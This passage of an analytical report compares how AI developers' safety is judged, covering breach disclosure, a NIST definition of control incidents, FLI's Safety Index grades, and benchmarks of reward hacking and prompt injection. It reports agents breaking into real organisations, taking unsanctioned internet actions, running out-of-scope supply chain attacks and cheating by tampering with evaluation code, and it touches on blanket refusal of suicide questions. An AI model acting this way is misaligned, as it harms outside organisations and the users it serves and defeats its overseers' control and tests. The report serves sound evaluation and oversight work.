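The argument for crediting companies that disclose breaches is that disclosure helps others find problems. Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's report, and the organisations Anthropic contacted learned of intrusions they had missed. If customers punish every breach they hear about, companies have a reason not to look for breaches.

Suppose that a disclosed breach costs a company D in lost business, while a concealed one costs C if it comes out, which happens with probability e. Concealment is then cheaper whenever

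e × C < D

If one in five hidden breaches becomes public, customers and regulators would have to punish a concealed breach more than five times as severely as a disclosed one to make disclosure the better choice.

The case against counting disclosure in a developer's favour is that much of it in 2026 was late or came under pressure. OpenAI confirmed the wiki episode after Reuters had reported it, and Google disclosed its three breaches after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. Developers also choose what to include in their reports. Anthropic's report ends with a comparison that favours Anthropic over OpenAI, although the company has arranged to discuss an outside review with METR, an independent evaluator. A developer's candour about a breach also leaves the victim no better off.

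Both arguments can be right if the assessor records the breach as harm and the disclosure as a safety practice. Credit for disclosure should go to companies that come forward before anyone else exposes them. Anthropic earned it in July, and OpenAI earned it for most of the six cases it published in September, but OpenAI's confirmation of the wiki episode and Google's disclosure don't qualify. The Medicare case falls in between, because OpenAI reported a breach that nobody else had noticed, but did so at least 29 days after finding it.

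Mandatory reporting would make this judgement less important. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support a reporting requirement, and the Australian government has said it wants dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027.

### An official definition

On 16 October, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI. The guidance uses the term "SI control incident", where SI stands for super intelligence. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, such an incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures by which the operator limits the task or keeps humans in charge. These limits can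 be explicit or implicit. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

"Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take the action. If a criminal hides instructions in a web page and an agent follows them, the agencies do not count the result as a control incident. This definition would exclude many misuse cases that a general incident database includes.

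The agencies' definition would settle some disagreements about what to count. OpenAI handled the wiki episode differently from the Hugging Face episode because only the latter had security consequences for an outside company. Both could be control incidents under the definition, which depends on whether the agents exceeded their limits.

Anthropic's breaches are harder to classify. The models had instructions to break into a target, and nobody had told them what was off limits, so Anthropic could argue that their actions were instructed. But the operator clearly did not intend an attack on a real company, and the agencies' examples include exploiting a weakness caused by human error. The breaches are better read as control incidents, at least in the runs where the model knew that the target was real. Two companies could still answer the question differently, and they could also disagree about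 what counts as "significant".

Even if companies fully agreed on the definition, their counts would not be comparable, because they would still differ in how much they use agents and how thoroughly they search for incidents. Reporting also remains voluntary except where another law applies. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the guidance asks companies to inform the public "as early as feasible", where appropriate, but this wording sets no deadline. Participants in a NIST workshop on managing AI incidents wanted common reporting formats and consistent terms, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

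A fair comparison would require each company to publish its control incidents and the number and kind of runs it searched. Among the cases in the table, Anthropic's figure of three incidents in 141,006 cybersecurity runs comes closest to this.

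## The AI Safety Index and its grades for companies

An assessor can give a company a practice-based grade for what it does about safety, such as testing its models and publishing the results, rather than counting its breaches or judging the harm that occurred. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has graded AI developers this way since December 2024. In July 2026, FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+, and failed xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral.

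### From evidence to a grade

FLI chooses the indicators, which are the practices and results it wants reviewers to consider. The July 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing, rewards for reporting faults |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety test scores, privacy, watermarks, past incidents, military use |
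| Safety frameworks | 4 | Published rules for identifying and limiting severe risks |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection of whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published model specifications, voluntary commitments, incident reporting, positions on regulation |

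Staff then gather company documents, test results and news reports on each indicator. They also survey every company about things companies rarely publish, such as how they treat whistleblowers and how they use new models internally. Five of the nine companies answered the latest survey. FLI cannot check what companies say about themselves and has to assume it is true.

A panel of outside experts reads this evidence and gives each company a letter from A+ to F in each domain. The latest panel had seven members, from universities and non-profits. Not everyone grades every domain, and reviewers decide for themselves how much each indicator matters. FLI converts the letters to numbers on the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4, a B is 3, a C is 2, a D is 1 and an F is 0, and a plus or minus changes the value by about 0.3. A domain score is the average of the reviewers' grades, and the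 overall score is the average of the domain scores:

overall score = sum of the six domain scores / 6

The published grades are consistent with a rule that gives each score the highest letter whose value it reaches. A B- requires 2.7, so Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+. A C+ requires 2.3, so OpenAI dropped to a C in July 2026 when its score went from 2.31 to 2.28. FLI's report is inconsistent about OpenAI's new grade, giving a C in the table and a C+ in the text.

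Since all six domains count equally, an indicator tends to count for more of the overall score when its domain has fewer indicators. If reviewers also weighted the indicators within a domain equally, each of the four on existential safety would make up 4.2% of the overall score, and each of the ten on information sharing 1.7%. The one indicator on past incidents would make up 1.9%. Reviewers can give incidents more weight, but the overall grade still depends mostly on practices.

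### The July 2026 grades

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
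| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The companies' ranking varies by domain. OpenAI narrowly came first in risk assessment, with the same letter grade as Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta is fourth overall but scores well below the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud on current harms. xAI ranks below both Chinese companies overall but above them in risk assessment and safety frameworks, partly because it has published a safety framework and they have not. The hospital group choosing a model for patient letters would probably care more about current harms than about plans for superhuman AI, so Meta's overall rank would be a poor guide.

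### Ranks over four editions

The first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024*, covered six companies. The institute added DeepSeek in the July 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, Alibaba Cloud in the December 2025 edition, and Mistral in July 2026. The table gives each company's rank, with its score in brackets.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
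|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 (2.13) | 1 (2.64) | 1 (2.67) | 1 (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 3 (1.32) | 2 (2.10) | 2 (2.31) | 2 (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | 2 (1.55) | 3 (1.76) | 3 (2.08) | 3 (2.01) |
| Meta | 6 (0.65) | 5 (1.06) | 6 (1.10) | 4 (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 4 (1.11) | 6 (0.62) | 5 (1.12) | 5 (0.88) |
| xAI | 5 (0.75) | 4 (1.23) | 4 (1.17) | 7 (0.65) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 8 (0.98) | 6 (0.87) |
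| DeepSeek | – | 7 (0.37) | 7 (1.02) | 8 (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 9 (0.33) |

One way to test stability is to take every pair of companies that appears in two consecutive editions and check whether their order reversed.

| Pair | Comparisons | Reversals |
|---|---|---|
| One company in the top three, one below | 36 | 0 |
| Both in the top three | 9 | 1 |
| Both below the top three | 19 | 8 |

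No company has moved into or out of the index's top three. Among the lower-ranked companies, 42% of pairs switched order between one edition and the next, compared with about half if the order were random. From December 2025 to July 2026, five of ten pairs switched. The order changes this often because the companies' scores change by more than the gaps between them. In December 2025, the companies in fourth to eighth place were within 0.19 points of each other, and by July 2026 their scores had changed by an average of 0.33 points.

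The stability at the top is weaker evidence than four separate studies would be, because four reviewers (David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell) sat on every panel, most indicators have carried over since July 2025, and reviewers can look up the earlier grades.

### Changes in the companies and changes in the method

Adding companies did not affect the ranks of those already in the index, because each newcomer started in last place. The set of indicators changed more, going from 42 to 33, then 35, then 37. Military use, for example, was an indicator in 2024, was absent from both 2025 editions and returned in 2026. The panel had seven members in the first edition, then six, eight and seven. Between the last two editions, two reviewers left and one joined.

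Meta rose from sixth to fourth, and would have done so even if its score had stayed at 1.10, because the companies that had been just above it all fell below 1.10. Its score also rose, with improvements in risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and information sharing. FLI's reviewers noted that Meta had run more evaluations and described its threats in more detail. The two indicators FLI added in July 2026, on past incidents and military use, do not explain the higher score, since both are in current harms, where Meta's grade fell from D+ to D-.

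The new indicators also explain little of xAI's fall from fourth to seventh. Its scores in the six domains fell by a total of 3.1 points. Its current harms score was only 0.57 in December, so that domain can account for at most 18% of the drop. xAI's grade for information sharing fell from C to D, and its grade for governance fell from D to F.

The survey may partly explain both changes. Meta answered it in July 2026 after leaving it unanswered in both 2025 editions, while xAI failed to submit a response for the first time. Taking part is itself an indicator, and the answers also provide evidence for other domains, such as details of whistleblowing policies. A company that doesn't reply can therefore lose points in several domains even if its practices have not changed.

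The Chinese companies' scores are the clearest sign that the grades depend on the method. In July 2025, FLI acknowledged that its approach was "rather Western-centric", because it rewards self-governance and public documents, which are less common in China, where regulation is stricter. In December, it gave reviewers an explanation of Chinese regulation, and a reviewer based in Beijing joined the panel. DeepSeek then gained 0.65 points and Z.ai 0.50, the two largest gains in that edition. By July 2026, DeepSeek had lost 0.55 points of its gain, although reviewers still received the explanation. DeepSeek had no published safety framework in either of the last two editions, so these large swings probably reflect changes in how reviewers judged it as well as in what it did.

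Nobody outside FLI can fully separate these causes, because FLI keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. If it released the grades without names, a reader could compare the two latest editions using only the grades from the six reviewers who took part in both.

### Disagreement between reviewers

In the published comments on governance, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that these companies had no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. All three received an F, but Alibaba Cloud received a D- even though reviewers cited a documented case of retaliation there. An F can therefore mean either that reviewers found bad practices or that they found almost no information. A buyer would want to know which, so the index should have had a separate class for "not enough data".

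Whether OpenAI's 2.28 is meaningfully higher than Google DeepMind's 2.01 also depends on how much the reviewers disagreed. Suppose four reviewers graded both companies in all six domains, giving 24 pairs of grades. If the pairs were independent, the gap of 0.27 would be statistically significant at the usual 95% level only if the differences within pairs had a standard deviation below about 0.7, roughly the distance from a C+ to a C-. But a reviewer who likes OpenAI's approach in one domain may well like it in others. Treating each of seven reviewers as a single independent opinion lowers the limit to about 0.3, or one grade step, and experts could easily differ by more than that.

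OpenAI has scored higher than Google DeepMind in three editions in a row, by 0.34, 0.23 and 0.27 points, and in July 2026 its letter grade was at least as high in every domain. This is some further evidence that the gap is not just noise, and the panels probably do have a slight preference for OpenAI's practices. That preference does not make OpenAI's products less likely to cause harm, and in December 2025 Google DeepMind scored higher on current harms, at 2.10 against 1.77.

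Unlike Kline, Rose and Walters's grades for employers, FLI's letter grades are based on fixed cut-offs, so companies with nearly equal scores can get different letters. The four editions support a simpler classification, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have better documented safety practices than the other companies. In the latest edition, Meta scored 0.69 below Google DeepMind and 0.44 above Z.ai, but one edition is not enough evidence to put it in a separate class.

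### The case for grading practices

Reviewers can assess a company's practices before anyone is hurt. For example, they can check whether the company lets outsiders test a model before release. A grade based on practices also doesn't require exposure figures, so it can cover a company with few users. Companies can act on their grades directly, because each edition of the index lists what each company should change.

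FLI hopes the publicity will create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards", according to its two-page summary of the July 2026 results, also titled Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who served on the first panel, argues in the web version of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024) that such evaluations help hold firms to their commitments and encourage competitors to adopt better practices.

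Some companies have made changes FLI wanted. In July 2025 it advised Anthropic to publish its whistleblowing policy, and by July 2026 Anthropic had done so. The number of companies giving substantive answers to its survey rose from two of six to five of nine. Either change could have had other causes. Over the same period, reputational pressure did not stop Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta from weakening or dropping promises to pause development if their systems became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reports these weakened promises.

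The grades barely reflected this retreat. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's change of policy had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, yet Anthropic's grade for its own framework rose from C+ to B-. Reviewers considered it the most detailed framework, with provisions for outside review. The higher grade is reasonable for the document, but a buyer could mistake it for a sign of stronger commitment. Russell's comments in the web version of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) are much harsher than the grades. He accuses companies of planning to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

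### Three objections

Critics can object that the index rewards disclosure rather than safety. In the 2024 edition, a company that chose not to engage with the survey lost one grade step in transparency. Only xAI and Zhipu AI gave substantive answers, and they received the highest grade in that domain, a C, while Anthropic received a D+. FLI acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, but says that it chooses indicators on which companies visibly differ, uses investigative journalism to find what companies leave out, and lets each company fill the gaps through the survey.

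That reply is only partly convincing, since a company can still choose which gaps to fill. But the information-sharing domain alone does not determine the July 2026 ranking. The letter grades show roughly what each company scored in each domain, so we can recalculate the overall scores without information sharing. The ranking stays the same, except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are 0.01 apart, might swap. However, disclosure also affects scores in the other domains, and this kind of calculation cannot remove that effect.

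The grades also reflect the panel's priorities. FLI devotes a whole domain to existential safety, although it notes that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address it. Readers who think these risks are remote will find the grades too harsh. Without this domain, Anthropic would have a B- and OpenAI a C+, but the order would again stay the same, apart from a possible swap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The choice of domains therefore affects the industry's overall grades more than the ranking of companies. FLI accepts that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements, and it broadened the panel geographically in December 2025.

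The most awkward objection is that the index's publisher, FLI, is also an advocate. It launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026, and one of the index's indicators records whether a company has endorsed FLI's own statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. According to an FLI press release by Cumming (2025), *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the head of Z.ai signed this statement shortly before the December 2025 grades came out. With equal weights, raising one information-sharing indicator from an F to an A adds 0.07 to the overall score. Z.ai finished 0.02 ahead of Meta in that edition, so the endorsement could have decided fifth place, though it could not have changed which companies were in the top three.

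FLI defends the grades by saying that outside experts assign them. It favours academics over people from industry to limit conflicts of interest, and it publishes the evidence it gives them. These measures help prevent FLI from picking the winners itself. But FLI also selects the experts and the indicators, and some panel members lead advocacy groups. *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post reproducing an IEEE Spectrum article, quotes FLI's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that the purpose "is not to shame anybody". This is hard to reconcile with the stated aim of reputational pressure, although a publisher can want companies to improve and still grade them fairly. FLI would answer the objection better by publishing each expert's grades than by describing its intentions.

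### Did the grades predict later incidents?

All the agent breaches disclosed in 2026 involved Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta, the four companies with the highest grades in the index. This seems at first to count against the index. If four of the nine companies were picked at random, the chance of picking these four would be one in 126.

Unequal disclosure and exposure explain the incident counts better than bad grading does. These companies run enormous numbers of agent tests, which creates more opportunities for a breach, and a company with a good grade for openness is more likely to disclose one. A company could therefore deserve a good grade for its practices and still have more known incidents than others.

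The timing also rules out a clean test. When FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, Anthropic's and Google's models had already broken into other organisations, but this became public only later. Meta has not said when its breach happened, so OpenAI is the only company whose breaches are all known to have happened after that date.

The evidence from other harms is also inconclusive. xAI had the lowest score for current harms in December 2025, which fits the reports cited by the July 2026 reviewers that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of others, including minors. But the reviewers also cited lawsuits over suicides and other deaths allegedly linked to chatbots from OpenAI and Character.AI, a company with ties to Google. Using the current harms score to predict incidents is also partly circular, because past incidents are now among its indicators.

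Even if all nine companies disclosed incidents equally, they would be too few to show whether the grades predict harm. Suppose that each of the four best-graded companies had a 30% chance of a serious incident over some period and each of the other five had a 70% chance. The grades would then be very informative, but a standard statistical test on the nine outcomes would detect the difference only about 20% of the time. A better test would cover several editions of the index and use comparable incident rates, which companies do not publish. Until they do, there is too little evidence to treat a grade for safety practices as a forecast of harm.

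## Standard tests that compare models

A tester who gives every model the same tasks can compare failure rates without relying on companies to publish incidents, because each model has the same known number of chances to fail. Two public trackers that launched on 1 December 2026 do this for dozens of models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which has 17 standard tests of how people could misuse a model and how it behaves as an agent. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis publishes a Safety Index, which measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

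### One trial and its score

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* scores reward hacking as the share of runs on ordinary tasks in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The company keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a separate test whose tasks offer ways to cheat, such as skipping a verification step, inferring the answer from nearby metadata or tampering with the functions that evaluate the work.

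Another of Gray Swan's benchmarks covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads. A patient's message to the hospital group could contain such instructions for the AI agent that writes the group's letters. News outlets report rates from this benchmark that count a model as compromised if at least one of 15 attacks succeeds. In an earlier Gray Swan competition, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it from the user, as the company's *Your AI agent can be compromised* describes.

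Scores depend heavily on how many attempts an attacker gets. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on this older Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Gray Swan's headline scores for chemical and biological misuse are based on only one attempt, so readers can't compare them directly with a prompt-injection score based on 15.

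Each trial in the Safety Index is a request that the model should either refuse or answer. The index combines five evaluations, according to Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026). One is based on the FORTRESS benchmark. Scale Labs says that experts write harmful prompts for FORTRESS and pair each with a harmless one. A panel of AI models then judges the answers against criteria written for each prompt.

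Artificial Analysis combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives refusals more weight. If refusals counted double, a model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 65% of harmless ones would score (2 × 95 + 65) / 3 = 85. A model that refuses 80% and answers 95% would also score 85, although it answers four times as many harmful requests and refuses one-seventh as many harmless ones. A buyer therefore needs both rates as well as the combined score.

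### Who pays for the tests

Gray Swan (2026) says that it funds its public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. But it also does private evaluations for AI labs, so some of the companies it ranks are its customers. It also sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits if buyers worry about attacks. On 2 December it added prompt-injection results for a model that carries its own name, a version of an NVIDIA model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet".

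NVIDIA, which makes AI models as well as chips, helped Gray Swan develop 12 of the 17 benchmarks. Those 12 cover cybersecurity, data protection, content safety, interaction with people, and bias. The tests of reward hacking, prompt injection, and chemical and biological misuse are not among the 12.

NVIDIA has also influenced what the Safety Index counts as harm. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*, the two companies developed the classification of risks that the index uses. Artificial Analysis started with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It left out bias, manipulation and data privacy, where the right response depends more on judgement or context. This makes the scores less controversial, but they don't cover privacy, which would matter a good deal to a hospital choosing a model.

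### The order changes with the hazard

The next table gives results from the launch of Gray Swan's tracker. Lower rates are better. The rates for the GPT-6.2 models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen come from the tracker's front page, and the rest come from iAfrica and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

| Test | What the rate measures | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Runs in which the agent cheated | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1%, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%, Grok 4.7 50.9%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
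| Prompt injection | At least one success in 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon 2.3%, Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.7%, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% |
| Chemical misuse | Success in one attempt | GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4%, GPT-6.2 Sol 2.3%, Gemini 4 Neon 5.7% |
| Biological misuse | Success in one attempt | GPT-6.2 Astra 2.9%, GPT-6.2 Sol 3.3%, Gemini 4 Neon 6.2% |

Gray Swan's press release puts the lowest reward-hacking rate at 0.7% instead of 0.8%. No decision should depend on a difference that small.

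OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, but two of Google's models resisted prompt injection best. According to iAfrica, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places on reward hacking, so Gemini 4 Argon, the leader on prompt injection, could have ranked no higher than eighth. A buyer who assumes that the best model on one test is the safest overall could therefore choose a model that handles a different hazard poorly.

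Models' results on different hazards are somewhat related. GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon rank in the same order on reward hacking, chemical misuse and biological misuse. Open-weight models from NVIDIA and Moonshot were among the worst for reward hacking, and NVIDIA's Nemotron and Moonshot's Kimi had the two highest prompt-injection rates in the table.

It is easier to show that a model is unsafe for a particular use than to show that it is safe, because one very bad result can be enough to reject it. An agent that reads messages from strangers should not run on a model if 94.3% of short series of attacks against that model succeed, however well it does on other tests. Calling a model safe for that use requires good results on every hazard the use involves, including those that no benchmark covers yet.

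### Models from the same developer

A developer's name is a poor substitute for a test of the particular model, because models from the same developer can differ widely. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, nearly eight times the rate of its Gemini 4 Neon. The three Google models in the table average 29.8%, which isn't close to the rate of any of them.

Part of this gap could be due to progress between generations, since Gemini 3.8 Flash is older. But Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Gemini 4 Neon, though they belong to the same generation and their reports are dated six days apart. A buyer who approved "Google" after reading Neon's results could end up with either of the other two models.

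Classifying models by developer can work when all of one company's models do better than everyone else's. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes July 2026 results from Anthropic that came close to this. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 2.6% against Mythos 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Sonnet 5. The rate was 16.5% for the best model from another company, Meta's Muse Spark, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Knowing that Anthropic made a model was therefore informative about its resistance to prompt injection that month.

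By December, Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranked first at 2.3%, with Anthropic's models close behind. The tracker now uses version 2.0 of its prompt-injection benchmark, so the July and December rates may not be comparable. Even so, the label no longer separated Anthropic's models from all the others, and a buyer who had adopted it in July would have needed to recheck it by December.

### Why 25 scenarios limit the evidence

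More runs make a score more precise only up to a point, because every run of a scenario offers the agent the same loophole. For 25 scenarios with m runs each and a correlation of ρ between runs of the same scenario, the correction for related tasks gives

equivalent independent runs = 25m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

As m grows, this approaches 25/ρ. The next table assumes a correlation of 0.3.

| Runs per scenario | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs |
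|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 |
| 10 | 250 | 68 |
| 100 | 2,500 | 81 |
| 1,000 | 25,000 | 83 |

Going from 2,500 runs to 25,000 adds the equivalent of only two independent runs. The extra runs give a more precise estimate of how often the agent cheats in those 25 scenarios, but almost no information about how it would behave in a new one.

The results for Claude Opus 4.5 suggest that such correlation is real. If every attack had an independent 4.7% chance of success, 100 attempts would include at least one success more than 99% of the time. The actual figure was 63%, probably because some situations were much harder to attack than others, and repeated attempts in the hard ones added little chance of success. Gray Swan's earlier competition drew more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, but these covered only 41 scenarios.

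A simple calculation shows which differences on the tracker could depend on a few scenarios. The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models is 3.3 percentage points. Averages over 25 scenarios can differ by this much because of a single scenario in which Astra never cheats and a Claude model cheats 82.5% of the time:

82.5 / 25 = 3.3

If the whole gap came from one such scenario, the usual 95% interval for the average difference would run from about −3.5 to 10.1 points, and a Claude model could easily come first on another set of scenarios. If the gap came from small differences in most of the 25 scenarios, the evidence that Astra cheats less would be much stronger. Results for each scenario would show which is the case.

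Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash are 54.8 points apart. One scenario can contribute at most 4 points to the average, so Neon must have done better on at least 14 of the 25. The tracker is therefore much stronger evidence for a difference between these two Google models than for ranking Astra above Claude.

### Actions or runs

The choice of what to count matters even more in a comparison from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. According to its *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in the same run, so Mythos 5 must account for the other nine runs.

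Mythos 5 took its 17 actions in 43 runs, or 0.40 per run, about seven times Sol's rate of 0.06. The share of runs with at least one such action was 21% for Mythos 5 and 2.9% for Sol, also a ratio of about seven.

However, the strength of the evidence changes a great deal. A standard exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two models had the same rate. The last row of the table shows the result if the nine runs by Mythos 5 were really four separate episodes, an assumption made for illustration.

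| What is counted | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Probability if the true rates are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 17 | 2 | 0.2% |
| Runs with at least one action | 9 | 1 | 2% |
| Separate episodes | 4 | 1 | 37% |

Counting actions treats each step of one attack as separate evidence about the model. An agent that creates a false identity, writes a misleading comment and sends a malicious file may have made only one decision to leave its task. Counting runs is better, but the runs were not fully independent. AISI found that the actions came mainly from a single sustained line of activity, and that later agents used accounts and files an earlier one had left behind.

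The result is good evidence that Mythos 5 can behave this way and weaker evidence that it does so more often than Sol. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. But in an earlier AISI comparison, reported in Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat more often than Claude Mythos Preview, a different Anthropic model (12.6% of runs compared with 7.8%).

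AISI also compared OpenAI's models in a simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an out-of-scope attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, however, OpenAI found in its own test that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both results may be accurate for their tasks, but neither shows that one of these models generally stays within its limits better than the other.

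### Anthropic's account of misleading scores

On 13 November 2026, Anthropic published advice on designing safety evaluations. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes its central point, that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Anthropic's models appear in these rankings, so the company has an interest in how testers design them. Readers can still check most of its criticisms against the trackers.

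Anthropic's first concern is that a test may measure the wrong thing. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that only counts refusals, but it would fail someone in a crisis who needs support and a way to reach human help. The Safety Index partly avoids this by including harmless requests, so a model can't get a high score by refusing everything. But its classification also includes self-harm, and a hospital would need to read the answers to learn whether a model that declined a request also directed the person to help, because a refusal count doesn't show this.

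Single-question tests also miss failures that develop over several questions. Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of a user who gradually disguises a romance scam as help for a widowed relative looking for a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless on its own. Anthropic recommends having one AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

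Longer conversations can have much higher failure rates even when the model's answers get no worse. If each answer has an independent 2% chance of being inappropriate, a conversation with ten answers has an 18% chance of containing at least one that is. Gray Swan's chemical and biological tests include attacks over several turns, and iAfrica reports that safeguards in these areas weaken under sustained pressure.

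Seemingly minor design choices can also change a score. Anthropic's examples include the order of the answer options and whether questions are multiple-choice or open-ended. AI models used as judges can miss harmful information, or give higher scores to longer answers or to models from their own developer. Such errors matter most when failures are rare. If a judge wrongly flagged one honest run in 200 as cheating, these errors would make up more than half of a measured cheating rate of 0.8%. Anthropic therefore recommends checking AI judges against human experts and reporting the statistical uncertainty.

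A model may recognise test questions that appeared in its training data, so Anthropic recommends new and varied ones. Gray Swan's private questions offer some protection against this, but four of the five evaluations in the Safety Index are public. The advantage of public questions is that outsiders can check them for mistakes, whereas they have to trust that Gray Swan's private scenarios are fair.

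### What a score with a stated setting can support

A score is easiest to defend as a claim about a particular version, test and setting. For example, another tester could try to reproduce the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in an average of 0.8% of runs across Gray Swan's 25 scenarios in November 2026, but calling the model safe claims much more than that result shows.

The setting includes any safeguards around the model. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models itself without safety classifiers, the filters that block harmful requests or answers. This is reasonable for a test of misuse, because someone who downloads a model can leave the filters out. But it can make an open-weight model look worse than a company's product built from it with filters. AISI ran its tests with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off,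 so those rates don't describe the public versions either.

A model's cheating rate on a test also doesn't predict its rate in use, because the test doesn't measure how often the model will get an opportunity to cheat. Suppose that one in 50 of the hospital group's 10 million letters gives the agent an opportunity like those in Gray Swan's scenarios, and that it takes these opportunities as often as it did in the test. The agent would then cheat on about 1,600 letters at a rate of 0.8%, 8,200 at 4.1% and 125,600 at 62.8%. If such opportunities were a hundred times rarer, all three numbers would be a hundred times smaller. The test still helps the group compare models, but the comparison assumes that a model behaves the same way when it can tell that it is being tested.

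The trackers are most useful to the hospital group for drawing up a shortlist. The group could rule out models that do very badly on prompt injection or reward hacking, and treat those with similar scores as tied. It should then have someone attack the vendor's finished agent by hiding instructions in sample patient messages, with the same model version, filters and permissions that the hospital would use.

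## Successive versions of OpenAI's Astra model

A standard test rates one version of a model, and vendors may replace that version within weeks. The hospital group's agent can then be running on a new model with no track record, and the group has to decide how much of the old model's record still counts. OpenAI's Astra models show why this is difficult. Between September and November 2026, OpenAI released one version, withheld the next because its behaviour had got worse, and released a third.

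### Three versions in 11 weeks

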